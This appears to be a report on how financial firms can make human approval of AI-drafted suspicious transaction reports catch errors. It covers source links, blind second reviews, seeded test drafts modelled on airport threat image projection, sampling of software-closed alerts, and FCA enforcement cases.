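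Software could instead set out the evidence for and against each conclusion, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes. If the software gave a weak innocent explanation, the suspicion would look stronger than it is, so the approver should write their own innocent explanation before reading the software's suggestions.

This measure fails when approvers fall back on stock phrases such as "The client may have been lucky", which fits every profitable trade. The requirement to name a record is meant to prevent this. Approvers can also go too far and reject any draft for which they can imagine an innocent explanation. Reasonable suspicion does not require the firm to rule out every innocent explanation, so a plausible one often belongs in the report itself.

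### Linking each statement to its source

Links to the source records have the best evidence of any measure here. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt claims that the debtor had not contested. Half the students had software that found relevant passages, confirmed that each quotation was in the file, and then wrote a recommendation with links to those passages.

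Students with the software correctly assessed 5.3 percentage points more of the legal requirements and spent about 13 seconds less on each, a quarter less time. The software helped most where the answer was hard to find in the documents. For example, students who used it made 62% fewer errors on whether the evidence supported the size of the debt. They still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The task was also easier to define than deciding whether to submit a STOR, because the students had a checklist of seven requirements, while no checklist can settle whether a suspicion is reasonable.

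*AI Watchdog* cites research that may explain why links helped when explanations of a fraud score did not. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A link that opens the right line of an account form makes checking easy, but an analyst given a list of facts that raised a score still has to do the whole task. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

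Links can still create false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 technology workers to judge the results of an AI agent that searches the web. A new screen linked each requirement of the task to the evidence and put a green tick beside those the agent believed it had met. With this screen, people took 230 seconds to correctly reject a result, instead of 271. But overall accuracy hardly changed (77% against 73%), and people who accepted a wrong result were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. On an approval screen, the approver, not the software, should add the ticks.

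Checking the links takes about ten minutes for a typical draft, and much of the benefit may come from the last few links. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs, each with one planted wrong figure. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may do better or worse, but the paper's method of weighing checking time against time lost to missed errors applies to them too. If nine lookups take 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, a full check is worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. If 5% of a firm's drafts are unfounded and a 40-minute review catches 40% of those, the review is worthwhile when the harm from an unfounded report is equivalent to more than about 33 hours of work.

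Good AI drafts probably won't save firms much time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), doctors changed only about 8% of the content of AI drafts but saved no time, because they still had to verify everything. People who do save a lot of time may have stopped checking. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without an edit, and one admitted not thinking much about the content.

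Links also don't reveal facts that the draft leaves out. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to count errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. But a few kinds of omission, such as failing to refer a patient for more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

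### When a second reviewer helps

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the approver let through 30 of the 50 unfounded ones. A second person who independently caught 40% of those would stop 12 more. If the second person read the drafts in the same way as the approver and missed the same problems, all 30 would still go out. If the second person also wrongly rejected 2% of the sound drafts, the firm would lose 19 more good reports. It is therefore better for the two to discuss a disagreement, or take it to a senior colleague, than for either to be able to stop a report alone.

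*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, likewise argues that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. Two approvers will both miss the March email if neither opens the client's messages, however carefully they read the draft.

A colleague's opinion may be harder to overrule than a machine's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers' odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. The second reviewer should therefore start from the records, without seeing the first reviewer's decision. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes a workable version, in which two reviewers rated each AI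 finding beside its source without seeing each other's ratings.

Software is a poor substitute for the analyst when checking for what a draft leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI checkers of clinical notes were much worse at noticing missing facts than wrong ones, and none of the five kinds of fix tested solved this. The paper cites a study in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, but noticed missing facts about as often as wrong ones.

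A second full review doubles the reviewing time. For the invented firm's 354 drafts a year, it would take another 236 hours, plus the time spent on disagreements. For a firm with eight drafts a year, it would take less than six hours.

### Sending cases to senior staff

Experience gives some protection against bad advice, but studies disagree about how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had sometimes marked a harmless feature. With these false marks, inexperienced readers called only 23% of such scans normal, down from 63%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports less protection among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the suggested category was wrong, the very experienced were right 45.5% of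 the time, down from 82.3%, while the inexperienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Senior staff are probably better at resisting bad advice, but they need the same evidence-first screen as everyone else.

The firm should decide in advance which cases go to them. If it relies on the approver's doubts, few cases will reach them, since the fraud analysts escalated far less once they saw a score. Recording a view first may not help either, because the radiologists who did so were less inclined to seek a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Reasonable triggers include a suspect who works for the firm, a suspicion that rests on timing alone, and a difference between the approver's first view and the draft. The software's stated confidence is a bad trigger because it may have little to do with whether the draft is right.

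Each referral takes up to 40 minutes of a senior person's time and may add a day's wait. If most drafts trigger a referral, the senior person becomes the routine approver and develops the same habits.

### Limits on caseload and freedom to reject

The best evidence for limiting caseloads is about time pressure rather than the number of cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's on average, and they seemed to rely on it more when short of time. At 40 minutes a draft, six drafts take four hours, which is a sensible daily limit. The invented firm gets only one or two drafts a day, so the limit would matter mainly when many arrive at once, for instance after the firm has found a gap in its surveillance. The firm would then need a trained deputy, because drafts over the limit would otherwise wait in a queue.

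Rejecting a draft should take no more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. A form that asks for a reason only when the approver rejects a draft makes approval easier, so it should ask for a reason either way. A reason that takes a minute to write is enough.

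The approver also needs to know that a reasoned rejection will not count against them, even if the client later turns out to be guilty. The firm can put this in its written policy, leave approval rates out of bonus decisions, and make sure the approver does not report to the person who prepared the draft. A policy alone will not convince anyone who has seen a colleague blamed for a rejection. The firm should not protect careless rejections, because an approver who rejects drafts without opening the records can do as much damage as one who approves everything.

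### One draft report, step by step

This procedure uses the takeover case and its draft again. The draft gives the wrong order time, includes an invented claim that the spouse advised the bidder, and omits the March email. The whole review takes 40 minutes.

1. **Records (10 minutes).** The screen shows the order record, the 12-month trading history, the account file and a timeline of news. It hides the draft, the score and the name of whoever prepared the case. The approver notes that the order came 23 minutes before the first news story and that the spouse works for the bidder's law firm, then records "report" with that reason. The screen locks the entry.
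2. **Innocent explanation (12 minutes).** The approver writes that the client may have been concentrating the account into fewer holdings, searches the messages and finds the March email.
3. **Draft (10 minutes).** The draft opens with each statement beside its source. The approver marks each one as supported, unsupported or wrong, then corrects the order time and the claim about the spouse.
4. **Gaps (5 minutes).** The screen lists the mailboxes, dates and recorded calls that the software searched, and those it did not. The approver checks for trades in related instruments and connected accounts.
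5. **Decision (3 minutes).** The screen offers "file", "do not file" and "return for more work" as buttons of equal size, and each requires a reason. The approver adds the March email and the remaining gaps to the report and files it.

If one of the firm's triggers applied, a senior colleague would review the case afresh from the records before the decision. A returned draft needs a deadline, because the duty to report without delay may already apply.

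### What to drop when time is short

A firm should first drop the second reviewer for drafts that meet none of its triggers, which saves 40 minutes each. If that is not enough, the approver can shorten the steps:

| Step | Full review | Short review | What the short review leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | Recalculating averages and comparisons |
| Innocent explanation | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | Every record except the likeliest one |
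| Draft | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | Sources for facts on which the suspicion does not depend |
| Gaps | 5 minutes | 1 minute | Related instruments and connected accounts |
| Decision | 3 minutes | 1 minute | All but a one-line reason |
| Total | 40 minutes | 13 minutes | |

An approver who is short of time should first cut the check of related trades, then the check of minor facts in the draft. The search for an innocent explanation should be the last to go, because no other step is likely to turn up something the draft left out. Dropping the written first view would save only a minute or two, and leaving the approver free to reject the draft takes no time. In the takeover case, the short review would find the March email only if the approver searched the client's messages first.

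## Testing whether the approval step catches errors

The override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that approvers reject, is the easiest figure for a firm to produce about its approval step. A low rate can come from excellent software or from approvers who sign without checking. To find out which, a firm needs to give approvers drafts whose faults it knows and look at what they do before they sign.

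### What an override rate of 1% can mean

Suppose the approvers at three firms each reject 10 of 1,000 drafts.

| Firm | Unfounded drafts | Unfounded drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Unfounded reports filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent software, careful approver | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average software, weak review | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Poor software, drafts rejected at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

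All three have an override rate of 1%. That rate depends on what share of drafts are unfounded, what share of those the approver rejects, and what share of the sound drafts the approver wrongly rejects. The firm can measure the last two with seeded cases, which are test cases with known right answers placed among real ones. It can then use the override rate to calculate what share of the software's drafts are unfounded.

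In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the approver rejected 40% of the unfounded drafts and 2% of the sound ones, for an override rate of 3.9%. From those figures alone, the firm could work out that (3.9 − 2) / (40 − 2), or 5%, of its drafts were unfounded. The calculation only works if the seeded drafts are about as hard to judge as real ones.

A firm should also count the corrections approvers make. In the takeover case, the approver fixed the order time, removed an invented claim and added the March email before filing the report. This counts as plain acceptance in the override rate, even though the approver changed the report a great deal.

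Several other measurements help to separate good software from absent review:

| Measurement | Good software, real review | Little or no review |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded drafts with known faults | Approvers reject or correct most of them | Approvers sign most of them |
| Blind second review of filed reports | Few faults | Many faults, unless the software is good |
| Review time | Longer for difficult cases | Much the same for every case |
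| Records opened before approval | The sources of the main facts | Only the draft |
| The regulator's follow-up questions | Mostly about points the firm considered | Often about errors in reports, or trades nobody examined |

### Fake threats at airport X-ray machines

Airports have used seeded cases for many years. Software inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray picture of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software inserted it.

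*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million fake threats and 728 officers. Officers who spotted more of the fakes were also more likely to pass covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. But the officers found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fakes. A firm whose approvers catch 90% of seeded faults should likewise expect them to catch a smaller share of real ones.

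About 100 fake threats per officer gave a rough indication of who was better. A reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, required 214 on average, and 0.9 required 481. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining.

The airport put fakes in 2.9% of bags, and an average officer saw 345 of them in six months. At the same rate, the invented firm's 354 drafts a year would include about ten seeded drafts, and a single approver would need 21 years to see 214 of them. The exact numbers may not apply to reading draft reports, but the firm clearly cannot rank its approvers this way, though it can still test the approval step as a whole.

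Fake test cases can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate the realism of 600 X-ray images in which software had inserted a fake threat. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 8% when the software had put the threat in a bag or suitcase and 65% when it had put the threat among loose items in a tray.

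The flaws made only a small difference. In a later experiment with 83 officers, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that badly aligned fake threats were easier to spot (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). They estimated that without that flaw, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the fakes instead of 11.7%.

A firm should make a seeded draft by altering a real, closed case. An invented client with no emails and a two-line trading history would stand out, but a changed employer in a thick account file probably would not. The firm should also keep replacing the faults it uses, because a test no longer separates good reviewers from average ones once nearly everyone scores near the maximum. Officers' scores rose over the four years at the airport, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from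 better skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

### How many seeded drafts a firm needs

If approvers miss a share p of seeded faults, the chance that they catch all n faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. If approvers catch every fault, 3/n is the approximate 95% upper limit on their miss rate, because approvers with a higher miss rate would catch every fault less than 5% of the time.

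| Seeded faults, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if the approvers catch the errors in all 30 seeded drafts, their true miss rate could therefore still be 10%. If they miss one, the upper limit on that rate rises to about 15%. Reviewing the 30 drafts takes 20 hours at 40 minutes each.

Small tests are much better at showing that an approval step is bad than at showing that it is good. An approver who catches 40% of faults has a 0.6% chance of missing ten in a row. If an approver misses all ten, the firm can be fairly sure after less than seven hours of testing that something is wrong.

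The seeded drafts should cover different faults, such as a wrong time, an invented link and a missing email, because an approver may be good at finding one and bad at another. With ten drafts of each kind, the upper limit on the miss rate for each kind is 26%, even if the approver catches all 30 faults. The test should also include some sound drafts, because otherwise an approver who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

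A firm that files eight reports a year cannot hide enough drafts with planted errors among them to test its approvers reliably. It could instead hold an announced exercise once a year with ten altered cases. People usually try harder when they know they are being tested, so the result would show what the approvers can do rather than what they normally do. A poor result would therefore be more worrying than the same result in a hidden test.

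### Running seeded cases safely

A seeded draft that reached the regulator would be a false allegation, possibly against a real client. The firm can prevent this with a few precautions:

1. Someone outside the approval team, but entitled to see the closed case, prepares the draft. This person changes the names and account numbers and records the fault and the right answer in a separate test log.
2. The filing system blocks the case number, so the draft cannot go to the FCA even if the approver signs it. The firm tests this block before using any seeded cases.
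3. The screen reveals the test as soon as the approver has decided, and shows any fault the approver missed.
4. The firm removes the case from client files, report counts and any data used to train software. It keeps only the test log, which an auditor may want to see.

If the firm skips the last step, an analyst might find an invented suspicion in a client's file two years later and treat it as part of a pattern.

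Some firms may prefer to insert an error into a copy of a draft awaiting approval, so that they don't have to prepare a whole test case. The approver must then review the real draft from the beginning. Similarly, airport officers tested with a fake threat must examine the bag again without it, because they may otherwise assume the bag is harmless.

The results should not affect anyone's pay or appraisal. Airports are stricter. EU rules require extra training for officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. But an airport officer sees hundreds of fakes, while an approver might see only ten seeded drafts a year, so one unlucky miss would lower the approver's score by ten percentage points. Approvers who feared punishment might also reject anything slightly odd, or warn each other about the tests.

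The firm should tell approvers in advance that seeded drafts exist, and use the results mainly to improve the screen, the software and the caseload. If one person misses almost everything, the firm has to act, but it should repeat the test and find out why before blaming anyone.

### Second reviews, review times and records opened

In a blind second review, another approver judges a sample of cases without knowing what the first one decided. The simplest measure is how often the two agree, but it can be misleading. If two approvers each reject 5 of the same 100 drafts but have no rejections in common, they still agree on 90.

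Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each reject 5% of drafts at random would agree on 90.5% of them, so the approvers in this example score slightly below zero. If two of the drafts they rejected were the same, they would agree on 94% and their kappa would be about 0.37.

Kappa is unstable when rejections are rare. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) had the same problem with a similar statistic. The officers scored 0.93 for agreement on how far other items covered the threat, but only 0.04 on whether the threat looked distorted, a flaw that hardly anyone reported. A firm with few rejections should therefore discuss each disagreement instead of relying on kappa.

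The overlap between two reviewers also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose each finds 20 unfounded drafts among the same 1,000, and eight of these are the same. The second reviewer has then found 40% of the first one's 20. If that reviewer finds 40% of all unfounded drafts, there are about 50 in total. The two found 32 between them, so both missed about 18. The estimate is too low if they tend to overlook the same faults.

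Review times are easier to collect. An approver who spends 12 minutes on a draft about a single share purchase and 12 minutes on one about six weeks of suspected manipulation is probably not checking the second draft properly, even if 12 minutes is a reasonable average. To interpret the times, the firm needs a measure of each case's difficulty that does not depend on the approver, such as the number of orders, accounts and messages. Recorded times can also be wrong, because an approver may leave a draft open over lunch or study the records before opening it.

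A log of the records opened is more specific. An approver who signed the takeover draft without opening the account file cannot have checked where the client's spouse worked, unless the screen showed it elsewhere. But people can open a file without reading it, and if the firm turns the log into a target, approvers will learn to click on every link. The log is therefore more useful for finding skipped reviews than for giving approvers credit.

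The regulator's questions are an outside check on the firm's process. When the FCA's own surveillance leads it to ask about a trade the firm did not report, the firm should establish whether the software produced an alert, who or what closed it, and whether anyone rejected a draft report. Questions about a report the firm did file can reveal facts it should have included. But an absence of questions is only weak evidence that the process is working, because the FCA may have missed the same trades.

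### Searching the alerts that software closed

These tests don't cover the alerts that never reach an approver. At the invented firm, software closes 270,000 alerts a year, six of which are reportable. A random sample of 3,000 would have about a 6.5% chance of containing at least one of the six. Reading the sample would take 180 hours at 3.6 minutes per alert, or 1,800 hours at the more careful pace of 36 minutes.

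If a check of 3,000 alerts finds nothing reportable, the 3/n rule implies that the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 270 alerts over the whole year. The firm would have to read about 106,000 closed alerts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, which would largely defeat the purpose of automating.

Sampling riskier alerts more heavily makes better use of the time. Suppose the firm picks out the riskiest tenth of the closed alerts, such as those on clients who bought a share for the first time shortly before news. If these 27,000 alerts include four of the six reportable ones, a sample of 3,000 from this group has about a 38% chance of containing at least one reportable alert.

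The firm should not select the group using the score of the model that closed the alerts, because the alerts it closed by mistake will have low risk scores. The firm should also read some alerts from the other nine-tenths, or it will not find out if its idea of risk is wrong. The below-threshold tests at U.S. Bank covered only activity just under the bank's cut-offs, so they could not detect suspicious activity further below them.

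The firm needs to correct results from a weighted sample before using them to describe all closed alerts. If it reads one in nine of the risky alerts, each reportable case it finds there stands for about nine. Riz à Porta and colleagues made a similar correction in 2022 because they had deliberately filled a quarter of their sample with fake threats that officers had missed. In normal work, officers missed only about 12% of fake threats.

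Because suspicious cases are rare, the firm can replay old ones it already knows about and check whether each would still reach an analyst. Past STORs, suspicions raised by traders and published enforcement cases are all suitable. Replay is especially useful after a software change, because the firm can compare results before and after.

Forty replayed cases without a loss are still consistent with a loss rate of about 7.5%. The larger weakness is that the firm can replay only cases that were caught, so the test reveals little about kinds of abuse that everyone has missed. A model may also do well on a case because the case was in its training data, and a language model's training data may include accounts of famous prosecutions. The firm should keep some cases out of training and change the details of published ones.

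### Faults that no reviewer could see

The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes three surveillance failures that began before any analyst had an alert to review:

- Firm A bought a system whose insider-dealing rule required both a large price move and a news story. Nobody noticed that the news feed was off, so the rule produced no alerts for more than three years. The firm found out when the FCA asked about trades it had not reported.
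- Firm B built its own rule for corporate bonds. Because of a coding mistake, the rule worked only if the firm also traded the bond on the day its price moved, so it could miss insider dealing in bonds that seldom trade. The firm discovered this after front-office staff raised a suspicion and compliance found no matching alert.
- Firm C let some clients connect directly to a trading venue. It believed for several years that its software was receiving these clients' orders, but it was not.

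Firm B's case is the most instructive because a review of its alerts would have suggested that the system worked well. The alerts were reasonable in number and good in quality, and some led to STORs. The firm could have found the fault earlier by checking, each time staff raised a suspicion themselves, whether the software had also produced an alert.

In 2023 the FCA also reviewed how nine investment banks tested their software for detecting front-running, which means trading ahead of a client's order to profit from its effect on the price. Most of the banks ran some kind of test each year, and most had formal procedures. But about half concentrated on calibration, which checks whether the thresholds are at the right level. Other tests check the rule's logic, its code, and whether the data are complete and accurate. Calibration would not have revealed Firm C's missing orders, because a bank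 can calibrate its thresholds even when the data are incomplete. The FCA acknowledges that it reviewed only one type of alert, so the banks may test their other rules differently.

Fake images test only how airport officers read X-rays, so airports also run covert tests, which can cover the whole checkpoint. Similarly, a surveillance team can enter an invented suspicious trade in a test copy of its order system and check whether it leads to an alert. The team must never place such orders on a real market, because they could themselves be manipulation.

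The test trades should include rarely traded instruments and every route by which clients send orders, or they would miss faults like those at Firms B and C. A test copy may differ from the live system. For example, Firm A's copy might have had a working news feed. So the firm should also pick real past trades that ought to have produced alerts and check that they did, and regularly compare the number of orders it handled with the number its software received.

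Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's international broker-dealer in London, had a more basic problem, because it did not know which kinds of abuse its software covered. In August 2022 the FCA fined it £12,553,800. The Market Abuse Regulation had taken effect in July 2016, but the firm did not finish comparing its surveillance with the new rules until January 2018. It then assessed 23 kinds of behaviour across 39 products and grouped the resulting risks by seriousness:

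| Risk group | Risks | Fully monitored | Partly monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (most serious) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 2 | 74 | 28 | 11 | 35 |
| Tier 3 | 148 | 49 | 12 | 87 |
| Tier 4 | 298 | 38 | 17 | 243 |
| Tail (unlikely but significant) | 77 | 32 | 15 | 30 |

The firm monitored only 52.7% of its Tier 2 risks, even counting partial coverage. It did not monitor the one Tier 2 risk in equities, which made up 73% of its daily trading volume, or any of the five in interest-rate products. These gaps would have remained even if analysts in Belfast had judged every alert correctly.

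Staff told the board in late 2016 that the work on the new regulation was complete. The working group coordinating that work had no designated owner, and its project tracker had no line for the comparison with the rules. The firm set aside about $230,000 for surveillance improvements in 2016 but never used the money because it had not yet worked out what it needed. In 2018 it spent about $14.5 million and 181,914 staff-hours, which would take the invented firm's 12 analysts roughly ten years to work. It closed all the Tier 2 gaps by the end of that year.

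### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should start with a list of the kinds of abuse the firm could encounter in each product, showing which ones its software monitors. Without this list, a sample of well-reasoned files may be as falsely reassuring as Firm B's alerts.

The auditor can then choose perhaps 20 cases, including reports the firm filed, drafts it rejected, and alerts closed by analysts and by software. For each case, the firm should be able to produce:

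- its reasons for filing or not filing, which the law already requires it to keep for cases it examined as potentially suspicious
- the draft exactly as the software wrote it, and the version the approver signed
- the approver's name, first view, decision time and list of records opened
- the version of the model, the prompt (the written instructions given to a language model), the detection rule and its thresholds on that date
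- the mailboxes, accounts and dates that the software searched.

Saving the original draft matters because a language model may write something different when the firm runs it again. Saving the prompt matters too, because one added sentence, such as an instruction to ignore trades below £10,000, can change which cases a person sees. Under the European Commission's regulation, firms must keep a written record of their surveillance systems, including any changes, for five years. The regulation does not mention prompts, but a new prompt that changes which trades the firm investigates very likely counts as a change to the system.

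A vendor may also update a model without the firm doing anything. The auditor should ask how the firm would find out, and whether it then reruns its known cases through the updated model. Kirk, Toms and colleagues suggest in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) that firms map their "autonomy footprint". For surveillance, this would be a list of the steps that software completes without a person, which the auditor could compare with the case logs.

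The auditor also needs to know who is accountable. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the UK's senior managers regime makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The responsible senior manager may be the head of compliance and does not have to be the person who signs each report. A manager who took reasonable steps is not in breach just because a report was missed.

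The regime was not designed for software that closes cases by itself. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Mills Review found the regime generally robust where AI supports human decisions, but was less confident about more autonomous systems. HSF Kramer advise firms to monitor outcomes continuously and to have evidence of how senior managers take reasonable steps. Both sources concern retail finance, but the advice also suits surveillance. If a manager received a report of a 1% override rate every quarter and never asked what it meant, they would have little evidence of reasonable steps. A manager who learned that approvers had caught only 12 of 30 seeded faults, and then paid for a better screen and a second test, would have a good defence even if the firm later missed a case.

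The formal requirements may soon be lighter. In its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, the UK government says it aims to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability strong. In July 2026 a bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements was before the House of Lords, and Simmons & Simmons expected it to become law by the end of the year (*SMCR+ View*, 2026). With less required paperwork, it would be more important for a firm to keep its own record of who is responsible for surveillance.

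A chart of responsibilities is not enough to show that the approval step catches errors, because the people in charge may understand their responsibilities differently. At Citigroup, one person in charge of a project thought it covered the whole regulation, while another thought it excluded surveillance. An auditor can check for similar confusion by separately asking the senior manager, the head of surveillance and the approver who decides which alerts the software may close, and comparing their answers.
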